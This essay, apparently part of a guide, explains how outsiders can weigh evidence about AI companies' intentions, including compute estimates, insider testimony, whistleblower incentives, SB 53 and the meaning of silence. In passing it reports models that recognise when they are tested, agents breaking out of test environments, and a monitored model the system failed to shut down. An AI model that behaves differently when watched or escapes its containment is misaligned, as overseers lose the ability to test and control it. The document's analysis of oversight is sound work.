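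Research papers show what a team could do some months before publication. Researchers have strong reasons to be accurate, since rivals will try to reproduce the results. But a company chooses what to publish and tends to hold back whatever would help competitors most, so a gap can be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. He could draw that inference because they had recently published so much. AI companies have become more secretive about nearly everything, so silence on one method is now much less informative.

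### How outsiders misjudged the size of Claude

Outsiders have long tried to estimate how many arithmetic operations go into training each leading model. Lawmakers have used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) to decide which models to regulate. Developers seldom publish their totals, so estimators multiply the number of chips they think a company used by each chip's top speed, the length of the training run and the fraction of top speed the chips achieve in practice. For example, 100,000 H100s, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would perform about 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 35% of top speed.

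On 4 December 2026, Anthropic revealed that such estimates had typically been too high for its models. Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10²⁶ operations. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said the same. He also said that algorithmic improvements explained many of the recent gains, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The total included reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

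The formula is sound, so the mistake must have come from the numbers estimators put into it. In the example, if the company used only a third of its chips for the run, the total falls to about 0.9 × 10²⁶, below the threshold. Outsiders can see roughly how many chips a company has but not how many it assigned to one model. Some estimators probably also extended the old trend, in which training compute grew four- to fivefold a year, or reasoned that such a capable model must have needed an enormous run. Neither argument is reliable, because better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less compute.

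A company's total compute spending is weak evidence of how large a model it is training. At the same chip speed and efficiency, 10²⁶ operations take about 80 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that is roughly $160 million, or less than 3% of the $5.6 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026. Failed attempts and experiments would add a lot, and Anthropic's chips and prices differ. Even so, a company could train a much larger model with little change in its compute bill, and the bill could multiply for other reasons.

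Anthropic did not give a figure for each model, so outsiders cannot tell from the correction how large the errors were. Vladimir Nesov, who makes such estimates himself, pointed out in reply to backslashN that the word "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more than 10²⁶. McCandlish also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals. If he is right, outsiders should lower their estimates for Claude by more than their estimates for OpenAI's or Google's models.

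McCandlish had some reason to exaggerate, because efficiency appeals to shareholders and Anthropic had been listed for only two weeks. But he acknowledged that the disclosure would help competitors, and he used it to argue for a regulatory threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵, which he expected to bring in more models from Anthropic than from most developers. He would have had little reason to make that argument if the figures were false.

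The error matters to anyone who wants to police an agreement to slow AI down. backslashN noted that several proposals depend on monitoring the largest clusters, on the assumption that dangerous models need them. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* had already argued that a single compute total can be misleading. In its example, the reasoning training behind OpenAI's o1 probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o but improved performance far more per operation.

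### Three records and a fourth

Suppose an outsider wants to know whether a company is expanding to serve more customers or to train a model ten times larger than its last. The outsider starts at 30% for the larger model and finds three records:

- A utility's filing shows that a new site will draw 300 megawatts. A large training run needs that much power, but so does a popular chatbot.
- A supplier's accounts show an order for 150,000 advanced chips with fast connections between them. Training needs the connections, but so does serving a model too big to fit on a single chip.
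- The company advertises for engineers to keep very large clusters running. A cluster that serves customers also breaks down, and customers complain sooner.

Each record might be slightly more likely if the larger model is coming, with a likelihood ratio of perhaps 1.2. Multiplying the three ratios would be a mistake, because a single decision to expand would produce all three records. Treated as one piece of evidence, the records raise the estimate from 30% to 34%.

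The log of the software that assigns work to the chips would distinguish between the two explanations. A company that only wanted to serve customers would almost never have a log showing that one training job had reserved 100,000 chips for the next three months. If such an entry were 20 times as likely under the other explanation, the estimate would rise from 34% to about 91%. Anthropic already publishes some figures on how it allocates its compute, and has written that it would expect them to shift if companies coordinated on pacing. But a total for research does not distinguish one enormous run from a thousand small ones, so the log would be much better evidence.

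Outsiders are unlikely to see the log. METR had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR added that much of the redacted material was open to several interpretations. So even if an independent evaluator read the log, the public would probably learn only what the evaluator was allowed to report.

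## Judging what an insider says

An outsider rarely sees the log of what runs on a company's chips, but some people have seen it and are willing to talk. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher in pretraining (the first stage of building a language model), resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". The first post had 169 million views by 13 September, according to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026).

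Much of the argument that followed was about whether to believe Coxon. That question is too broad, because he made several claims, and for some of them he was no better placed than anyone else to know the truth.

### Taking an account apart

It helps to go through any insider's account in the same order:

1. Establish what the person could see. Find out the job, the team and the dates, then ask which meetings and documents the job would have involved.
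2. Split the account into things the person witnessed, things the person heard, inferences about other people's motives, and forecasts.
3. Ask what the person gains or loses by speaking.
4. Look for details that someone else could check, such as a date, a number or the name of a document.

Suppose an engineer tells a reporter that her team skipped the last round of tests before a launch, and that her manager said the chief executive had set the date. She adds that the leaders care only about beating Google and will skip the tests again next time.

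The insider saw the skipped tests herself, so that claim depends only on her honesty and memory. The story about the date passed through her manager and then her. If she repeats things accurately nine times in ten and her manager is right about such things seven times in ten, the story is about 63% likely to be true. Her view of what the leaders care about is an inference, and she may never have met them. Her forecast is only as reliable as the facts and inferences behind it, though it is tempting to quote because it is the closest of the four claims to what an outsider wants to know.

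Insiders are rarely in the room when a company's leaders make a decision, or read the message announcing it. Most testimony about what a company intends is therefore hearsay or inference, even when the witness is honest and senior.

Checkable details are useful because each one is another chance to catch a lie. A lack of them is weaker evidence, because an honest person may leave details out to protect colleagues or comply with a secrecy agreement.

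### The Admiralty code

Intelligence services record some of this with the Admiralty code, which gives each report a letter for the source and a number for the information. NATO countries still use versions of it.

| Source | Information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
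| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

F and 6 mean that the analyst has no basis for a grade, not that the grade is the worst, so a first-time source usually gets an F however honest he seems. The grades for the source and the information are supposed to be independent, because a habitual liar can pass on something true and a trusted source can be mistaken.

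Coxon wrote in his third post that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he hears the same people express fear. He had made no earlier disclosures that anyone could check, so his reliability grade is F, meaning it can't be judged.

Coxon's account probably merits a grade of 2. Within hours, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called the account broadly accurate. Days later, Amodei said that the industry had lied "for too long" about AI risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). A grade of 1 would need independent confirmation, and these were people from the same company responding to a widely discussed post. They also confirmed that people were afraid more clearly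 than they confirmed that people spoke differently in public and in private.

So the grade is F2. An analyst who made it C2 because Coxon's colleagues had backed him up would be counting their support twice, since it concerns the claim, which the number already covers.

### Whether analysts use the two scales as intended

In *Quantitative Interpretation of Two Qualitative Scales Used to Rate Military Intelligence* (1975), Michael Samet tested the code on American army officers, who use such scales at work. He asked them how likely reports were to be true, given their grades. The officers attached widely different probabilities to the same grade. They also gave the information's grade more weight than the source's, and did not treat the two as independent.

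Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy*, ran two experiments with professional intelligence analysts, 25 in one and 27 in the other. Each analyst estimated the probability that information was accurate for all 72 combinations of the six letters, the six numbers and two levels of secrecy. The researchers repeated ten of the combinations to see whether analysts gave the same answer twice.

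The analysts followed the order of the scales but treated the steps as unequal. They grouped the top three grades as good and the next two as bad, with "cannot be judged" in between. When the letter and number conflicted, as in A5 or E1, analysts agreed less with one another and with their own earlier answers. Secrecy made no significant difference.

The samples were small and the task was artificial, since the analysts judged grades without a report to read. Even so, the result is a concern for anyone grading whistleblowers, because an unknown person who says something plausible often gets a mixed grade, and the analysts judged mixed grades least consistently.

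Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, argue that fixed scales of this kind hide subjective judgement instead of guiding it. They recommend that analysts state a numerical probability that the information is accurate and revise it as new information arrives. They also want those who collect information to work more closely with those who analyse it. An outsider can do something similar by reading the whole interview or asking the reporter.

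Giving a number also requires the analyst to specify the claim being judged. For Coxon's third post, an outsider might put 90% on "some senior people were franker in private" and only 60% on "many executives were franker in private". F2 covers both claims without distinguishing them.

The probabilities are still subjective, and an analyst can invent 60% as easily as a letter grade. But readers can later check whether about 60% of the claims an analyst rated at 60% turned out to be true, which they can't do with a rating like "fairly reliable".

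### What Coxon knew

Coxon's posts, several of which appear in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), gave few details. He was more specific in an interview with Mills in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Together, the posts and the interview contain all four kinds of claim.

| What Coxon said | Kind of claim | Bearing on intention |
|---|---|---|
| Models know when they are being tested | Witnessed | None directly, but a company that trusts its tests may miss the danger that should make it stop |
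| He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast competitors | Witnessed, as an absence | Some, in Anthropic's favour |
| Senior people express fear that they play down in the press | Heard | Shows what they believe, not what they would do |
| Anthropic races because it believes nobody else will act responsibly | Inference about motives | The most direct of the six |
| A company under pressure to race has to cut corners | Forecast | A prediction about conduct, with no decision behind it yet |
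| AI systems will soon be able to hack anything | Forecast | None |

Coxon's most widely noticed claim, that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, is harder to judge. He was well placed to report what his colleagues think, but many readers took the claim as his own forecast of extinction. A pretraining researcher may know better than outsiders how fast models are improving, but he has no special knowledge of whether they will kill everyone.

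Coxon had been at Anthropic only a short time, though accounts differ on how long. He told Mills four months, but paddo cites a report that he joined in July, which would make it ten weeks at most. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces a reply to the thread in which the political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that Coxon could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". An employment record would settle the question. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) had a headline about what he had seen in three years "at the lab", although he had spent most of those years at OpenAI. Bremmer's objection is a good one for Coxon's claims about Anthropic but doesn't apply to what he said about OpenAI.

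Coxon's short access also limits the weight of his most favourable remark about Anthropic, that he hadn't seen a safety failure there. The remark is believable, because he had resigned in protest and had every reason to mention a failure if he knew of one. But he might not have noticed one. Suppose an outsider thought there was a 30% chance that Anthropic had compromised safety during those months, and that someone in Coxon's job would have noticed one such compromise in five. His remark would lower the outsider's estimate only to about 26%. The same remark from a person who signed off every launch, and would have noticed four in five, would lower it to about 8%.

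Anthropic staff have to stay six months before any of their shares vest (become theirs to keep), and Coxon told Mills he left two months too early. With the company preparing to go public, someone who merely disliked the job would probably have waited. Coxon therefore probably believes what he says, though the value of the shares is unknown and a sincere belief can still be wrong. He still has shares in OpenAI, which might have given him a reason to attack Anthropic, but he attacked OpenAI too, so those shares count slightly in his favour.

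Coxon also gained a great deal of attention. According to paddo, sceptics noticed that The Wall Street Journal ran an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the thread appeared. The timing shows that he had planned the publicity, but most people with something important to announce would do the same, so it is hardly evidence of bad faith.

### The critics and the colleague who agreed

Coxon's critics disputed different parts of the account. *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (Hamiel, 2026) disputes the forecast of imminent extinction, calling it "absolutely preposterous". *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the worries "made up". If Huang meant that the staff were pretending, several of them contradicted him in public. Nvidia also sells the industry most of its chips and would lose sales in a slowdown.

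The most useful criticism came from Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*. She pointed out that Coxon offered no emails, named no project that regulators could shut down, and described no occasion when leaders ignored a warning. This seriously weakens his accusation that the companies are behaving irresponsibly, since readers have only his judgement to go on. It does little to weaken his claim about what his colleagues believe, because they could confirm that themselves, and some did.

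Hubinger's reply is better testimony than Coxon's on whether Anthropic has a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. He wrote that it does not yet have one and is "not clearly on track to". As head of alignment science, he would know if it did. The admission was also awkward for his employer, which praised its own safeguards in its official statement to CBS. Two other parts of the same post are weaker evidence. His claim that Anthropic "is trying its best" is a judgement about motives, and he has an obvious reason to believe it. His estimate of a more than 10% chance of human extinction within the next decade is a forecast about AI in general, so it doesn't show that he expects an Anthropic model to be responsible.

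Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, described Hubinger's statement as unprompted, but Hubinger posted it in reply to Coxon's thread, about 80 minutes later. The two had also worked at the same company and heard many of the same arguments, so their agreement counts for less than that of two independent witnesses. Zeteo's list of nine insiders sounding the alarm has a similar weakness. It includes people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but Zeteo was collecting people who agreed, and employees who thought Coxon was wrong had little reason to say so during the controversy.

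Hubinger's estimate changed as others repeated it. He wrote "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. A summary on paddo's page puts it at over 10% "this decade", which ends about six years sooner. By late November, The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026) reported it as a "nonzero chance", which almost anyone would accept. The original post, if readers can find it, is a better basis for judging his claim than the retellings.

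### When the chief executive agrees

On 13 September Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. paddo concluded that when a chief executive agrees with the whistleblower, "the disagreement was never about the facts". If so, outsiders could stop arguing over Coxon's evidence.

Amodei did not say which parts he agreed with. In his essay the day before, he had expressed the same worries as Coxon about recursive self-improvement and about AI agents breaking out of test environments. Coxon thought the remedy might include a temporary ban on improving what models can do, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

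That difference is partly about facts. According to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026), Amodei believes that slowing down could give alignment research an extra year or two and greatly reduce the risk. Someone who expects alignment to take ten years would consider that too little time. The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic is acting responsibly and what rivals would do if it stopped.

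Agreeing was also the easier choice for Amodei. Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public, its own alignment lead had just endorsed the critic, and a flat denial would have started a fight with its staff. If nine in ten chief executives who were worried would have agreed, and seven in ten who only wanted the story to pass would have done the same, the likelihood ratio in favor of real worry is about 1.3. Amodei's long record of similar warnings is much better evidence that he means it.

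Even complete agreement about the danger would not settle what Anthropic will do. Coxon comes closest to addressing this in his fourth post, where he wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. If Amodei accepts this description, he is confirming that Anthropic intends to keep building while others do. That fits the company's safety policy, so it should only slightly change the views of an outsider who has read the policy.

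Two people in the same industry who agree may share a mistake. Hamiel's title makes this point rudely. The 2024 survey of AI researchers, most of them academics, is a better check on whether the danger is a company delusion than testimony from any number of Anthropic employees.

### A named witness and two dozen unnamed ones

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in early October 2026 and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he had led transparency work on the company's safety team. *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, adds that he led the drafting of OpenAI's current safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. A reader can infer roughly what he saw from these roles. He had to know what the tests had found and what the company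 chose to publish about the results. He would have known less about the finances or the board's plans.

His essay also includes claims that can be checked. He wrote that after the attack on Hugging Face, once OpenAI had strengthened its defences, monitors raised an alarm about another model but the system did not shut it down, and that staff stopped the training run by hand two and a half hours later. OpenAI has records that would show whether this is right, and a court or regulator could demand them. Robinson may have learned the timing from an incident report rather than firsthand, but drafting safety reports would have given him good reason to read one carefully.

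He also wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying safely or preventing a reactor from melting down. He limited the claim to what he knew, and an outsider could test it against staff biographies.

His broader criticism is an inference. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports his argument that OpenAI has thrived by trial and error, and that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" whose scale grows with the models. Readers can judge that argument without trusting Robinson. He also described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. Coming from a critic, that is fair evidence against a theory of bad intentions. It suggests that haste might keep OpenAI from stopping in time, even if its staff wanted to stop.

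According to Constantin, OpenAI replied by describing tighter security, more work with outside testers and better live monitoring, and didn't contest any of Robinson's details. Companies often correct a named critic who has a number wrong, so the lack of a correction mildly supports those details.

Seven weeks later, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful unreleased models could be safely released. Her sources were more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, including some outside the companies. She reported arguments over whether to keep future models for internal use only and whether to train new ones at all. Employees told her they feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

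If accurate, this bears more directly on what the companies intend than anything Coxon or Robinson said. But because the sources are anonymous, readers can't take most of the steps that made Robinson's account useful. Nobody outside Axios can tell whether a given source attends meetings with the chief executive or only hears about them, or whether the source owns shares or wants to damage a rival faction. Some of the two dozen may have already spoken publicly in September, so a reader could count the same person twice.

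Two dozen worried sources can be a small share of a company's staff. If only 2% of 5,000 employees were this worried, a reporter would have 100 people to choose from and could easily find 24 for an article. So the number supports "some employees", and "many" is the reporter's judgement. All 24 might also be describing the same alarming test result, if it was discussed at length inside the company.

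On the Admiralty scale, each unnamed source is an F (reliability cannot be judged), so the reader has to grade the reporter instead. Mills knows who the sources are and can weigh their jobs and motives, and Axios would suffer if the story proved wrong. A reader who has followed her earlier reporting might reasonably give her a B or C. The story is then one fairly reliable summary of many conversations, which is valuable but much weaker evidence than two dozen separate testimonies.

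Anonymous accounts have one advantage over resignations, which is that they can come from people who still work at the company and would lose their jobs if named. These people know about recent events, whereas Coxon's knowledge of Anthropic stopped on 8 September.

The companies' replies to Mills were on the record. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and mentioned delays to pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. This was probably the delay that Amodei announced six days later. "May" commits the company to nothing, but the spokesperson did not deny that staff were having the argument. An outsider can fairly conclude from the report only that, in late November, people at both companies were still arguing over whether to release or even train the next models. That makes "no decision has been made" and "the leadership is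 divided" more likely explanations of the companies' behavior, but it does not show which side will win.

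## Who speaks, who stays silent, and what silence shows

Mills's two dozen sources chose to talk to a reporter when most of their colleagues did not. Outsiders mostly hear from insiders who have left, who object strongly enough to take a risk, or who have their employer's permission to speak. People who leave or object tend to make a company look worse than its staff as a whole would, and approved speakers make it look better.

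In one week of February 2026, safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly and warned of risks, as Barrett reported in *AI safety shake-up* (2026). If a company of 4,000 people lost a tenth of them each year, about eight would leave in an average week, so a few public resignations don't show that staff are leaving in unusual numbers.

Journalists also hear mainly about complaints that went badly, so concerns that a company dealt with properly rarely become stories. James Ball, who has worked with many whistleblowers, writes in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that almost all of them had tried an official channel without success before approaching the media or legislators.

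Selection can also make a company look better. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, the vast majority of employees threatened to quit unless he returned. According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), they preferred working at a traditional startup, whose commercial prospects would make their shares worth millions of dollars. Anyone who doubted Altman would have had to break with nearly every colleague and risk that money, so the near-unanimity is weak evidence of what each employee thought of him.

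### Ten complaints from two different companies

Suppose two companies each have 1,000 employees, and ten at each publicly complain that their leaders neglect safety. At Company A, 20 employees hold this view, and half of them speak out because they risk little by doing so. At Company B, 400 hold it, but only one in 40 speaks out because anyone who does loses a fortune in shares. An outsider who only counts complaints can't tell that the concern is far more widespread at Company B.

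To estimate the number of objectors, an outsider has to divide the number of complaints by the share of objectors who complain, and that share is usually a guess. Here, with 10 complaints, guesses from 2.5% to 50% give estimates from 400 objectors down to 20.

It helps to watch how the number of complaints changes when the penalty for speaking changes. If Company B stopped taking people's shares and one objector in ten then spoke, complaints would rise from 10 to 40 although nobody had changed their mind. Company A has only 20 objectors, so it could never produce 40 complaints. An outsider who didn't know about the new rule might mistake the rise at Company B for a collapse in morale.

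### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

According to The Information, until 2024 OpenAI required departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, promising not to criticise the company, if they wanted to keep their vested equity. These employees stood to lose shares they had already earned, whereas Coxon gave up shares that had not yet vested. After Vox reported on the terms in May 2024, OpenAI said it was removing some of the harsher ones. That July, Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety.

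Silence from someone who left OpenAI under the old exit agreement was nearly useless as evidence, because the agreement would have kept them quiet whether they were satisfied or horrified.

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. Ordinary whistleblower law didn't help much, they added, because it covers illegal conduct and many AI risks break no law. They asked AI companies to:

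- drop agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and not to punish critics through their vested shares;
- give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- let staff raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- refrain from retaliating against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

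The signatures are some evidence of how risky it was to speak. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous, while five of the seven who had left gave their names. The only current employee to sign by name worked at Google DeepMind.

Platformer found the charges thin. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, made only one specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times article: that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. The signatories could reply that their agreements forbade them to say more, but they could say this even if they had nothing to add.

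A company that lifts a ban on criticism can still enforce confidentiality. OpenAI (2026) wrote when announcing its current policy that current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. A former researcher can therefore publicly call the company reckless but may be unable to describe the test result that prompted the remark. Similar duties may partly explain why Coxon gave so few details.

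### Where staff can take a concern

OpenAI first published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024. In July of that year, insiders had complained that the company's non-disclosure agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before going to regulators, which OpenAI denied. The January 2026 version of the policy (OpenAI, 2026) offers an anonymous reporting line, forbids retaliation, and lets staff go to outside authorities without telling the company. It also lists leaks to the media as misconduct.

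When someone escalates a safety concern, OpenAI says its goal is to determine whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It does not consider this a formal investigation. The process would probably not help an employee who complains that executives fully understand a danger and are going ahead anyway, and that is the complaint outsiders would most like to hear about.

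Anthropic published a policy in December 2025 for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI, a group that campaigns for such policies, called it partial in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). What staff can report under the policy depends on what Anthropic has promised, so they could no longer report a breach of its pledge to pause after the company dropped it two months later.

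California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, gives some of these promises legal force. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway, according to the text on FindLaw. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

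| What someone wants to report | Whom SB 53 and California's general whistleblower law protect |
|---|---|
| The company broke the law, for instance by publishing a false statement about catastrophic risk | Any employee who tells the authorities or a superior |
| A catastrophic risk that breaks no law | Only staff responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents |
| A smaller risk that breaks no law | Nobody |
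| Any of these, to a journalist | Nobody |
| Any of these, by a contractor or outside evaluator | Nobody, unless a court decides that a long-term contractor is really an employee |

Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law is unclear about which employees count as responsible for safety incidents, and the state can fine a company only $10,000 for each act of retaliation. An employee can also sue for damages. The law covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and in January 2026 LawAI knew of only two, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic is probably covered too, since Kaplan said that most of the year's Claude models fell below that figure, which suggests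 that at least one did not.

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for what it called a "breach of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), the company reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had set messages to auto-delete in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked for the safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI says it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, but they say they never shared confidential information outside the company. Any messages that could settle the dispute may be gone. If the researchers had told Redwood about a danger, SB 53 would do little to protect them, because it does not cover disclosures to outside research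 groups.

The researchers said the firings would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, and OpenAI responded to this claim in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The firings may have that effect even if OpenAI's account is correct, because most of the researchers' colleagues can't see the evidence either.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

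Nobody knows what share of worried AI employees speak up, but researchers have better data on corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits, screened out frivolous ones, and read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed the fraud. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal, because the scandal was already emerging when Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called the whistleblower, became known.

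Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 17% of the frauds that did not come out through the companies' own governance, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%). But they also note that few frauds can happen without several employees knowing.

Employees were more likely to expose fraud when they could be paid for it. Under the federal False Claims Act, people who reveal that a company has defrauded the government can collect 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. In healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The researchers tested whether the gap arose because healthcare attracted more frivolous suits, because employees spoke up more in regulated industries, or because companies had fewer layers of management. None of these explained it, but the whole sample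 contained only 27 employee whistleblowers.

Among the employees who gave their names, 82% alleged that their employers had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. People who expected worse treatment presumably kept quiet, so speaking up would probably have hurt the average employee with something to report more than it hurt those who spoke. The study found no evidence that employee protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the Enron scandal, had any effect. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers without paying them, which is a reason to expect few new ones from it.

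Some 29% of the named employees had sued for wrongful dismissal, and Dyck and colleagues couldn't tell whether those people had lost their jobs for complaining or had complained because they lost their jobs. The same doubt applies to Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer who now heads the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. In a lawsuit described in Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim alleges that the company's co-founder Jimmy Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was to give its leaders a presentation on AI safety. The lawsuit became public nine months later. Kim also says that Elon Musk, who founded xAI, expected proper safety testing and that Ba flouted those instructions. If that is true, it is better evidence of divided leadership than of a company-wide decision to neglect safety.

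### When nobody complains

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute noted that no whistleblowing or retaliation incident at Anthropic had become public since its previous report that summer. How reassuring this is depends on how many people would know about a problem and how likely each would be to speak.

Suppose a company has secretly decided to ignore its safety policy at the next launch, and 100 employees know. If each independently has a 1% chance of speaking out, the chance that all of them stay silent is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Employees are unlikely to report a plan that doesn't exist, so the likelihood ratio of silence is about 0.37. An outsider who thought the plan 30% likely should lower that to 14%. If only five people know, the ratio is 0.95 and the estimate falls to 29%.

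Fear makes silence less informative. If a round of firings cut each person's chance of speaking to 0.2%, the ratio with 100 people would be 0.82, and silence would lower the estimate only to 26%. The fraud data give a similar figure, since someone other than an employee was the first to expose 83% of the frauds, though in some of those cases an employee may have been about to speak. Employees' decisions also aren't independent, because one dismissal can frighten a whole department and one public critic can embolden it.

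Staff may also be complaining where outsiders can't hear them. In October 2026, twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly in testing. Constantin describes the letter, which relies on The New York Times for this claim. The lawmakers added that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter in August.

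California's attorney general must begin publishing annual summaries of whistleblower reports by January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The summaries should give outsiders some idea of how many complaints never reach the press.

### Papers that stopped appearing

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei can split spontaneously, the Nuclear Museum records. Igor Golovin, who worked with the head of the Soviet bomb project, later said that the complete lack of response from American physicists helped convince the Soviets that America was developing a bomb, according to a passage quoted by JF Ptak Science Books. By 1942 Flyorov was in the Red Army. He wrote to Stalin that the absence of fission papers pointed to a Western bomb project, and recommended that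 Soviet scientists resume their research and start building a bomb, Scientific Russia reports.

The strength of his inference depends on how much more likely the silence was if America had a bomb project than if it did not. A government with a project would almost certainly have suppressed the papers, so suppose the probability of silence was 90% in that case. Without a project, the papers might still have stopped because American physicists had moved to other war work, or because their government was keeping fission results from Germany as a precaution. But fission was one of the most exciting subjects in physics, and researchers were unlikely to drop it all at once, so suppose the probability was only 10%. The likelihood ratio is then 9, which would raise a 10% suspicion to 50%.

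Flyorov was right, but Moscow had other evidence. According to Högselius and Klüppelberg in *Bomb Geographies*, Soviet intelligence had reported British and American work on a fission weapon soon after Germany invaded in June 1941. Flyorov's story is also famous because he was right. Other people may have noticed gaps in journals that meant nothing, and historians would have had little reason to record those cases.

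The same calculation gives a much weaker result when an AI company publishes less research than it used to. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that the company secretly plans to hand its research over to AI systems. Perhaps 90% of companies with such a plan would publish less, but so would 80% of companies without one, because rivals copy published methods. The ratio is about 1.1, so the estimate rises only to 22%. National security is another innocent explanation, and OpenAI gives it as a reason for protecting trade secrets.

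A company's silence on one subject is more informative if it keeps publishing on related ones. In September 2026, Anthropic released figures on how it allocates its computing power. Suppose it stopped updating them but kept publishing its other safety research. Commercial secrecy would be a weaker explanation, because competitors had already seen the earlier figures. If half of the companies hiding a large shift towards automated research would do this, but only a tenth of other companies would, the likelihood ratio would be 5, and a 20% suspicion that Anthropic was hiding such a shift would rise to about 56%. If an outside evaluator confirmed an ordinary reason, such as a change in how the company counts its chips, the estimate would fall again.

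## Reading leaked and court-disclosed documents

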